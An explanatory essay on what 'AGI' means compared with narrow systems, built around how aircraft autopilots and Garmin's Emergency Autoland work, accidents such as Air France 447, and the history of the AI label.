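# What Advanced AI Would Actually Do: Describing Capabilities Beyond Narrow, Task-Specific Systems

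## What is a narrow system, and what would a general one be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that could do many kinds of work, including work its makers never planned for, about as well as a capable person or better. Most machines that do skilled work today are narrow, meaning that engineers built each one for a single task or a short list of tasks. An airliner's autopilot, for example, can hold a heading and an altitude for hours, which is tiring work for a human pilot, but hardly anyone calls it artificial intelligence.

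Forecasts of advanced AI tend to include a grand name for the system but very little about the work it would do. A typical forecast is that a "human-level" system, or one "smarter than us", will arrive by a certain year. A hospital manager planning for such a system would need to know what work the hospital could hand over to it, which these labels don't specify. Part of the problem is that everyday speech blurs several differences that matter here.

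### Tasks, capabilities and labels

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as adding up a month's receipts. A job is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper adds up receipts, but also chases missing invoices, notices that a supplier has billed twice and explains the figures to the owner. A role adds responsibility for the outcome. If the tax office finds an error, somebody has to answer for it, even if a calculator made it. Calculators and spreadsheets took over the adding decades ago, but there are still bookkeepers. So the claim that a machine "can do accounting" could mean that it does the sums, that it does all of a bookkeeper's work, or that a firm could leave the books to it.

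Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Most family cars can go well above the speed limit but seldom do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, that a definition of AGI should rest on capability alone, because legal, social or ethical obstacles can keep a capable system from being used. The conditions matter because, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the ability people credit to an AI model depends on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

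Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do, by any technique. A dishwasher does it with a pump, a heater and a timer. Automatic elevators replaced human operators with buttons and relays, and no computer scientist would call them AI. Chess programs, by contrast, came out of AI research but put few people out of work. The autopilot is plainly automation. Whether it is also AI depends partly on how people use the label, which they tend to withdraw from a technique once it works reliably (the "AI effect").

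A narrow system can do only the tasks it was built for, while a general system can also attempt tasks its designers didn't plan for. An autopilot can't draft an apology to delayed passengers, because it has no way to take the request. A general system could try, though it might write a poor apology. Generality is a matter of degree. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term "AGI", concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality on five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, contrasts these with the two levels, "narrow" and "general", that Morris and colleagues use.

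### Breadth and skill

How many things a system can do is a separate question from how well it does them. A pocket calculator beats every human at long division but can do nothing outside arithmetic. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Early chatbots could do many things, but most of them not very well. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals could match a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple programming. On most other tasks, including mathematics, they rated them about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. George Musser draws the same contrast in a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He describes calculators as "superhuman but narrow" and the first large language models as general, "though barely articulate".

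People who talk about AGI often conflate breadth with skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many of those who use the term now mean superintelligence, a system well beyond the human level. But a calculator is already superhuman at arithmetic, and even a mediocre chatbot in 2023 was arguably general. Most forecasters have in mind a system that can do a wide range of tasks and meets a high standard on most of them. Skill alone also doesn't make a machine AI. Morris and colleagues list calculator software under "No AI", although no human can keep up with it.

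### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most current talk of AGI is about large language models, programs that developers train to predict the next word of a text without writing the rules of grammar or the facts of geography into them by hand. As more than 100 experts explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Later training rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. Predicting words is a less narrow task than it sounds, because a model has to pick up some chemistry to predict how a chemistry lesson will continue. Agüera y Arcas argues on these grounds that mastery of language opens up an unlimited range of other tasks. Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they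 answer, which can help them avoid mistakes. In the report's example, a model that worked through the clues of a riddle correctly answered "coffee bean", while one that replied at once answered "sugar cube". The public uses these models through products that contain one or more of them. ChatGPT, for instance, adds a chat window and web access.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Most current agents are language models with extra software that gives them a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. If a user asks for a cheap train trip to Lyon, an agent can look up fares, find that a strike has closed the line that day, try the following day and fill in the booking form. The word also has an older and much wider sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions, and under the earliest, from Stuart Russell and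 Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so autopilots and thermostats both qualify. A definition from 2023 adds that nobody has specified the system's behavior in advance, which seems to rule both of them out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy and generality as separate scales, which is useful because a system can have one without the other. For example, a driverless taxi can work all day without a driver but do nothing except drive.

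A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Developers train models on text from across the internet, which can include the test questions and inflate scores, much as seeing an exam beforehand inflates a pupil's mark. Scores can mislead even when the model hasn't seen the questions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine that scores well on a human exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score could. Scores also depend on the software used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar environments, when the testers used their standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between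 requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, warned that new technology could set off an arms race. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud's examples included running a mine or a factory, analyzing intelligence data, planning a battle, and piloting an airplane. Autopilots had been steering aircraft for decades by 1997, so Gubrud presumably meant the pilot's whole job, not only holding a course.

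Few people took up the phrase, and another group arrived at it independently a few years later. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers it as around 2002. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper for the book, combines the old title and the new term, giving the book's name as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

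The term "strong AI" already existed, but Goertzel disliked it, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the builders of systems like Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new term, "artificial general intelligence", also gave offense. Mitchell describes it as an attempt by frustrated researchers to recover the field's original goal when colleagues were busy with single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative". She thought it split the field into people with a serious aim and people wasting their time, and that some of the supposedly trivial work on games later helped the whole field advance.

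The book also defined AGI differently from Gubrud, and the term has been used for both ideas ever since, which still causes confusion. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the book's definition covered systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones. It did not refer to human performance, whereas Gubrud's definition required systems to rival the brain.

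Companies then made AGI a business goal. At a conference near San Francisco in August 2010, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, named AGI as the thing to build, according to a profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' site. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from METR, which tests AI systems, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that have said they intend to build it. Meanwhile, robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, Mitchell notes, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, rather than work in mines and factories.

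### What a date for AGI would be a date of

OpenAI and Microsoft learned how little the term "AGI" specifies when they used it in a contract. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI insisted on a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The contract did not define AGI. In 2023 the two companies added a financial trigger of around $100 billion in profit, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI conditions with fixed dates, so Microsoft's license now runs to 2032 and the revenue sharing to 2030.

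A forecaster who writes "AGI by 2030" has the same problem. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, so on their reading the forecast had come true before 2024. METR sets a far higher bar, using the term for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that last for months. METR also cites a standard of 10% annual growth in the world economy. A system could meet METR's description for years before growth reached that rate, if firms were slow to adopt it or regulators held it back. Conversely, a company could in principle pass the $100 billion test by earning that much from a narrow product that everybody bought. Even the modest-sounding definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?", as Morris and colleagues point out.

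Two forecasters can therefore agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 but expect quite different worlds, or expect the same machines but disagree about the date. Burnell and colleagues complain that the ambiguity "fuels subjective claims", and the AGI Society observed that executives who announced AGI in September 2026 named no definition or test. A forecast that others could check would have to state, much as an autopilot's specification does, what work the machine does, what conditions it needs, what standard it reaches and what people still have to do themselves.

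## What does an aircraft autopilot do, and what does it leave to the pilot?

An autopilot keeps an aircraft on a path that a pilot has chosen. If the pilot sets 5,000 feet and presses a button, the autopilot moves the controls to keep the aircraft at that altitude. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, splits this work into two steps, determining which control movements will produce the path and then making them. The pilot still has to choose the altitude and notice if it was wrong.

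### The control loop

An autopilot starts with sensor measurements. Air pressure falls with height, so a pressure sensor can serve as an altimeter. Pitot probes, which are tubes that face the oncoming air, measure speed. Gyroscopes or their electronic successors measure how far the nose points up and how far the wings tilt, and other instruments supply the heading and position.

A computer subtracts the measured value from the target to get the error, then uses the error to calculate a correction. Small motors called servos then move the control surfaces, which are hinged panels on the wings and tail. The elevator, on the tail, raises or lowers the nose. The aircraft responds, the sensors measure again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call this a control loop. A thermostat uses the same kind of loop to control a room's temperature by switching a boiler on and off.

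The difficult part is choosing the size of the correction. A simple thermostat has only "on" and "off", so the room drifts a little above and below the target, which hardly matters in a living room. An aircraft that corrected its altitude that way would pitch up and down all day. Most industrial controllers use a gentler rule, which IEEE's *Three-term control* describes as a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Its usual name is proportional–integral–derivative, or PID, control:

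correction = (Kp × error) + (Ki × error added up over time) + (Kd × rate of change of error)

The three K's are gains, numbers that engineers tune for each machine. Suppose the target is 5,000 feet, and the aircraft is at 4,800 feet and climbing at 20 feet per second. The error is 200 feet, and it is changing at −20 feet per second because the climb is reducing it. For illustration, we use round numbers for the gains, with a proportional gain of 0.02 degrees per foot, a derivative gain of 0.1 degrees per foot per second, and the integral term set to zero.

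- The proportional term is 0.02 × 200 = 4 degrees nose up.
- The derivative term is 0.1 × (−20) = −2 degrees.
- The sum is 4 − 2 = 2 degrees nose up, compared with the nose position for level flight.

The derivative term prevents an overshoot. If the aircraft is still climbing at 20 feet per second when it reaches 4,900 feet, the two terms cancel. At 4,950 feet they add up to 1 − 2 = −1, so the autopilot lowers the nose while the aircraft is still below its target, and the climb flattens out. With the proportional term alone, the autopilot would still hold the nose up at 4,950 feet, and the aircraft would climb past 5,000.

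The integral term corrects errors that persist. Suppose ice on the wings means the aircraft needs an extra degree of nose-up to stay level. With the other two terms alone, it would settle 50 feet too low, because it takes a 50-foot error to produce that degree. The integral term keeps growing as long as the error lasts. With a gain of 0.001 degrees per foot per second, it would add a degree after 20 seconds at 50 feet low, and it would keep adjusting until the aircraft was back at 5,000 feet.

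This arithmetic does not represent the purpose of the flight, so the control loop can work correctly with a bad target. An autopilot in heading mode does not follow the route the pilot has programmed and, the FAA warns, will hold the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If a pilot selects a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, many autopilots will keep raising the nose until the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, which is called a stall.

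### Modes, routes and automatic landing

Pilots choose among several modes, each with a different target for the loop. One holds a heading, another an altitude, another a rate of climb. Some modes can take over from others. A pilot can set a climb of 500 feet per minute and "arm" the altitude mode at 7,000 feet, and the autopilot will level off there. If the pilot forgets to arm it, the aircraft may climb past 7,000 feet.

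The flight management computer sits above the modes. It stores the route as a series of points and supplies the next point when the aircraft reaches one. Most autopilots in small aircraft can't work the throttle, so the pilot usually has to. Airliners commonly have an autothrottle too.

The layers make flying easier but create new ways to make mistakes, since the same number can mean different things in different modes. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, cites the 1992 crash of Air Inter Flight 148, which killed 87 people. The crew of the Airbus A320 had probably entered a command in the wrong autopilot mode.

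Engineers built these layers over most of a century. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabilizer at an airplane safety competition on the Seine, near Paris, on June 18, 1914. Of the 57 entries, only his carried such a device, according to HistoryNet. Its gyroscopes, spinning wheels that resist tilting, gave the machine a reference for "level". The device kept the biplane steady while Sperry flew past the crowd with both hands in the air and his mechanic, Emil Cachin, stood on a wing. In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky set out the mathematical theory of the three-term rule in an analysis of automatic ship steering for the US Navy.

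Automatic landing dates back to 1937, when two US Army officers named Crane and Holloman switched on the receivers in a Fokker near Patterson Field, Ohio, and the airplane followed radio beacons down to a landing without their help, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Autolanding*. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in an engineering journal, records the first "Autoflare" landing in scheduled service on June 10, 1965, when a British European Airways Trident carrying 80 passengers landed at London Heathrow. The flare is the moment just before touchdown when the nose comes up to soften the landing.

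Airliners now routinely land themselves in fog too thick for a pilot to see through. This relies on the same kind of loop as holding an altitude, though it looks harder. The aircraft uses radio beams from the runway to measure how far it has strayed from the correct path, and a radar altimeter to measure its height over the last few feet. The standards for automatic landing call for two or three of each critical device, in case one fails, and the airport needs suitable equipment too.

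### Which tasks, and who watches

The word "autopilot" suggests a machine that replaces a pilot, and "autonomous aircraft" suggests it more strongly. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), published in September of that year, avoids both implications. Its central idea is that designers automate specific tasks, not aircraft. To the FAA, "autonomous aircraft" is too broad a term to help anyone set safety requirements, and even "navigating" may need breaking down into smaller tasks first. The framework sorts the automation of each task into four categories:

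| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot watch it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

A display that shows the pilot where to point the nose is assistive. An ordinary autopilot is supervised, since the FAA's handbook tells pilots to keep checking its mode and the aircraft's path and to be ready to take over. The electronic controls on a modern jet engine are close to autonomous. The pilot selects more or less thrust, but a computer meters the fuel, which no pilot could do by hand.

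Most of the difficulty is in moving from "alternative" to "autonomous" automation. Alternative automation can have gaps because a pilot will do the task when conditions don't suit the machine, but autonomous automation has to recognize and handle every condition it could meet, including ones its designers didn't think of. The FAA observes that pilots have traditionally managed failures and surroundings that neither the designer nor the airline anticipated, and that this becomes difficult or impossible for them once a task is fully autonomous.

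Automation can reduce a pilot's workload on a quiet flight but increase it in an emergency, when the pilot has to understand the fault and the automation at the same time. Pilots who rarely fly by hand also get worse at it.

### Air France 447 and the edge of the envelope

A machine's operating envelope is the range of conditions its engineers designed it to work in. For an autopilot, this includes limits on turbulence and height above the ground, and it also requires accurate sensor readings. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost accurate sensor readings over the Atlantic. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

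The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet. At 02:10 UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrottle, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the system as "reacting as designed", which is fair, because an autopilot that corrects for a false speed could do a lot of harm.

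The aircraft was still flyable, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the copilot kept making nose-up inputs. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The measured speeds then became invalid again and the warning stopped, although the wings were still stalled. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back, which probably made it harder to recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

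This kind of failure had been foreseen. A procedure for unreliable speed readings existed, and all three pilots had practiced such a failure in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The designers had left the diagnosis to the crew, but BEA found that the crew neither connected the lost speeds with the procedure nor recognized the stall. The accident is therefore evidence of where the autopilot's competence ended, but it is not evidence that people can be relied on beyond that point.

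Sometimes, though, pilots find a way to control an aircraft that no designer planned. On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The control surfaces no longer responded, so an autopilot could not have moved them. The manufacturer had considered this failure too unlikely to need a procedure. Captain Alfred Haynes and the crew, with help from Dennis Fitch, an instructor who was traveling as a passenger, found that they could steer by giving one wing engine more power than the other. They reached the Sioux City airport. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

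The crew had used the throttles in a way nobody had taught them. Engineers could automate the technique once they knew about it, and in 1995 a NASA team landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, with a computer steering by engine thrust alone. With narrow systems, people usually work out what to do before somebody builds a machine that does it.

### What is left on an ordinary flight

Few pilots will ever face anything like either emergency. Even on an uneventful flight, however, the autopilot leaves them a long list of work, most of which has little to do with moving the controls:

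- Pilots negotiate with air traffic controllers. A controller may offer a shortcut or ask for a climb, and the pilot has to judge whether the aircraft can do it. The Air France crew had wanted to climb out of the cloud, for example, but concluded that the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher.
- They weigh diversions. If there are storms over the destination, the crew can wait, turn back or land somewhere else, and the best choice depends on fuel, weather, runway length and what will happen to the passengers afterward.
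- They deal with people. When a passenger has chest pains, somebody has to find out how serious it is, get medical advice and decide whether the nearest runway is better than a farther one close to a good hospital.
- They settle conflicts between instruments. If two displays show different speeds, the pilot has to work out which one is wrong, perhaps from the engine power and the position of the nose. The FAA advises pilots who are in doubt to fly the aircraft first and cut the automation back as far as possible.
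- They manage the autopilot itself, by entering the route, changing it when a controller does, checking the mode and deciding when to switch the whole thing off. Many flight manuals discourage or forbid altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence.

A machine could do parts of some of these tasks well. A computer, for example, can compare fuel with distance faster than any pilot. But the parts come up together, often along with something that isn't on the list. A passenger may fall sick, and the pilot may need a controller's approval to divert to an airport where the fog is getting thicker.

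### How far Autoland has moved the line

Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, has automated one version of that whole sequence. Its Emergency Autoland takes over when the pilot of a small aircraft or business jet can no longer fly. The inspiration was a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew for hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing in South Dakota. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, and the FAA certified the system in 2020.

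A passenger can start Autoland with a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that it can also start by itself after erratic flying or after an automatic descent for low cabin pressure, if the pilot doesn't respond. Autoland broadcasts a Mayday call, then pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It picks an airport using factors such as runway size, wind and rain. It then flies there, lowers the wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

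Autoland therefore does several of the pilot's tasks. It chooses where to divert and communicates with controllers in a limited way, though it can't negotiate with them. Garmin made this possible by narrowing the problem to one in which any suitable airport will do, controllers will clear the way, and the alternative is probably a crash. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that this last point let the company certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. The target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours.

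Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were awake, and landed the plane safely at the airport it had chosen, Rocky Mountain Metropolitan near Denver.

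The pilots could have switched Autoland off. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said they left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". For instance, the pilots couldn't take back the radio while leaving the flying to Autoland, and in a recording one of them explains that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The Air Current points out that Autoland can't abandon a landing and try again, and that the flight manual didn't tell pilots this. In the FAA's terms, Garmin had designed automation that needed no supervision, and the two capable pilots who tried to supervise it lacked the information and controls to do so.

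So the landing is good evidence that Autoland can bring an aircraft down in bad conditions, but it didn't test the case Garmin built the system for, in which nobody aboard can fly. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation by October 2026. The system has meanwhile spread to more aircraft, though still only for emergencies and not for ordinary flights. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports new approvals for business jets that year, and *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro* (Daleo, 2026) reports that US and European regulators approved it for the PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop.

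Other projects do aim at ordinary flights. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a program called ALIAS to add a removable robot co-pilot to existing aircraft. One contractor, Aurora Flight Sciences, put a robot arm in the co-pilot's seat to work the normal switches and levers, and in 2017 it landed a simulated Boeing 737. Another, Sikorsky, connected its system directly to the controls of a Black Hawk helicopter, which flew for half an hour over Kentucky in February 2022 with nobody aboard. Engineers still had to supply the procedures that the robot arm followed, even though it looks much more like a general pilot than a box of servos does.

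Reliable Robotics, a California company, is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan that would stay on from taxiing to landing. The company eventually wants to move the pilot from the aircraft to the ground. Brandon Suarez, one of its vice presidents, told The Air Current that a trained pilot there would remain "responsible and accountable for the safety of the flight operation". Europe's roadmap puts fully autonomous airliners some time after 2050, while the FAA's framework, as The Air Current reported, is not tied to a timetable.

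## Why is an autopilot not usually called AI?

An autopilot counts as an agent under the oldest definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, and some people do call it AI. In online arguments, programmers have listed it with face recognition and adaptive cruise control as AI that people stopped calling AI once it became useful.

Most people don't call an autopilot AI, and there are four common explanations. The first is that people wrote the autopilot's rules, whereas an AI system learns or infers its own. The second is that the autopilot came out of control engineering, not AI research. The third is that people stop calling a machine AI once it works. The fourth is that an autopilot does only one thing. All four sound reasonable for an autopilot, so testing them means applying them to other machines.

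### Rules that people wrote

*Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, American Scientist, 2019) ranks machines by what they can learn. It puts autopilots, thermostats and factory robots at "Level 0", which it calls automation, not machine intelligence. An autopilot constantly adjusts the controls, but it never changes the formula it uses to adjust them. The autopilot in the earlier example lowers the nose by one degree at 4,950 feet, and it would do the same after ten thousand flights.

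Developers build a spam filter differently. People label many emails as "spam" or "not spam", and a learning algorithm finds patterns that separate the two groups. The filter can then sort emails that nobody has labeled. The developers choose the algorithm and the examples, but they don't write the rule the filter uses.

If a safety inspector asks why the autopilot lowers the nose at that point, an engineer can point to the derivative term, but nobody can give that kind of answer for one of the thousands of weights in a neural network. According to slides from a standards group of SAE International (2025), engineers can trace each piece of conventional source code back to something the aircraft needs to do, but they can't do this for the low-level design that a machine produces from data.

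But AI researchers also spent decades writing rules by hand. A traditional chess program, for example, uses a method called minimax, which involves no learning. It looks ahead at the possible moves, scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. Suppose move A allows replies that score +3 and −5, while move B allows replies that score +1 and 0. The program chooses B because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −5.

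Medical expert systems didn't learn either. Their developers interviewed doctors and wrote down the doctors' knowledge as rules. One rule might link a fever and a stiff neck to possible meningitis, and another might link possible meningitis to a spinal tap. For a patient with both symptoms, the program could combine the rules and recommend the test. Denning and Lewis put both kinds of program one level above the autopilot because they apply logical rules, even though the stated reason for excluding the autopilot was that it can't learn.

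The explanation might still work if it counted inference as well as learning, but it is hard to say where calculation ends and inference begins. Chaining medical rules certainly looks more like reasoning than adding up three terms does. Yet both systems produced results that nobody had entered. The expert system reached its conclusion about this patient by applying medical rules, and the autopilot calculated "2 degrees nose up" from the altitude and the rate of climb.

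### Why McCarthy wanted a new name

The autopilot is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Sperry demonstrated an autopilot to a crowd on the Seine 41 years before McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a "2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. The study's premise, which Mishra quotes in a post on the naming of the field, was that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

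The study of self-correcting machines already had a name, "cybernetics", which the mathematician Norbert Wiener took from the Greek for "steersman". Wiener had worked on aiming guns during the Second World War. The name suits the autopilot, since Minorsky had worked out the theory of its control rule by studying how to steer ships.

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", as he wrote in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the concentration of cybernetics on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. The autopilots of the time were analog feedback machines, so McCarthy was separating the new field from devices like them. He also recalled that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to stress publicly that the key to AI was programming computers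 rather than building machines.

McCarthy wrote this more than thirty years after the event, and he had another motive. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes two histories of the field on a book that McCarthy had edited with Claude Shannon. McCarthy wanted a livelier title, but Shannon thought the alternatives too flashy and insisted on *Automata Studies*. Most of the papers they received were about the mathematics of automata. McCarthy was more interested in language and games, so he decided to be firmer about the name next time. Several people at Dartmouth still objected to "artificial intelligence". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, preferred "complex information processing".

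Once two fields have separate names, they tend to train separate people. In a passage reprinted in Mirowski's *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (2003), Simon described this happening between AI and operations research, the mathematical study of management problems. Researchers applied the two side by side in the decade after 1955, but the fields parted after about 1960, and later generations in each hardly knew the other's techniques. Something similar probably happened with control engineering. An engineer who designs autopilots today may spend the day writing software, but learned the trade from control engineers and has little reason to call the work AI.

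This history explains quite well why the autopilot wasn't called AI at first, but not why it never acquired the label later, as other technologies did. Artzi, drawing on an essay by Stephanie Dick, notes that machine learning came to be called "AI" more through outside funding programs and publicity than because its researchers wanted the label. McCarthy was also less strict about simple machines than his choice of name suggests. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes his 1979 statement that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs".

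### The AI effect

AI researchers have complained for more than fifty years that people stop using the label for whatever the field gets working. The complaint exists in many versions, often with the wrong name or date attached. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced them to their earliest known sources. These are some of the main ones:

| Saying | Credited to | Earliest known source |
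|---|---|---|
| AI is a name for the problems we can't yet solve properly by computer (paraphrased) | Bertram Raphael | Donald Michie, 1971 |
| "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Larry Tesler | Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 |
| "If it's useful, it isn't AI" | Anonymous | May 1982 |
| "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous | September 1982 |
| "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | John McCarthy | Bertrand Meyer, October 2011 |

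The last line is the best known, but there is little evidence that McCarthy said it. Meyer attributed it to him only after McCarthy's death, and three popular books on AI that repeat it all rely on a 2012 article. Tesler, a computer scientist, did say something like the line named after him. In his *CV*, he dates it to about 1970 and corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity by its intelligence and so have to find another word for anything a machine or an animal can do.

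The sayings give different reasons why a technology stops being called AI. Raphael's is about which problems researchers work on, and Tesler's is about human pride. The two anonymous sayings are about usefulness and understanding. Language models are useful to many people, but nobody can fully explain how they produce a particular answer. So far they are still called AI, which fits the explanation based on understanding better than the one based on usefulness. O'Toole suggests that the old attitude may be obsolete.

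Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the field's founders for her history *Machines Who Think*, described two ways that programs lose the AI label. In 1979 she wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. She also described an "odd paradox", quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, in which other fields absorb the programs that succeed and AI researchers are left with the problems they haven't solved. This can happen without any prejudice against machines. O'Toole gives the example of symbolic mathematics, such as getting a computer to do integration, which was an early goal of AI but became part of the study of algorithms after researchers made good progress on it.

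Route-finding is another example. In a conversation quoted by the designer Appleton, Stuart Russell says that the directions on a phone come from a classic AI algorithm of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and that nobody thinks of it as AI anymore.

The AI effect is real, but it is a poor explanation of the autopilot, because people never called autopilots AI and so had no label to withdraw. Autopilots were reliable before there was a field called AI, and no AI laboratory ever had them as its unsolved problem.

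### What Deep Blue's critics objected to

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 is the standard example of the AI effect. Chess had seemed to require thought, but after the machine won, critics said that it had only searched through moves. They seem to have changed their criteria for thought after a machine met them.

McCarthy was one of the critics. His book review *AI as Sport* (1997), published a month after the match, cites the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's saying that chess is the Drosophila of AI. Drosophila are the fruit flies that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy wrote that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race, "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought computer chess had developed in the same way.

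His complaint was quite specific. Human players look only at promising moves. Early programs did too, but they sometimes discarded good ones, so around 1969 programmers switched to examining every move, which was possible because a chess position offers only about 40. Human players also divide the board into areas, think about each one and then consider how they interact. Chess programs didn't, and McCarthy predicted that they would do badly on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as usual. He wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. (He later added that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.)

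McCarthy had been saying this before Deep Blue won. In a draft, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become like a sport and a business. So he didn't change his standard after the win. He accepted that Deep Blue played superb chess but denied that it had taught researchers much about intelligence.

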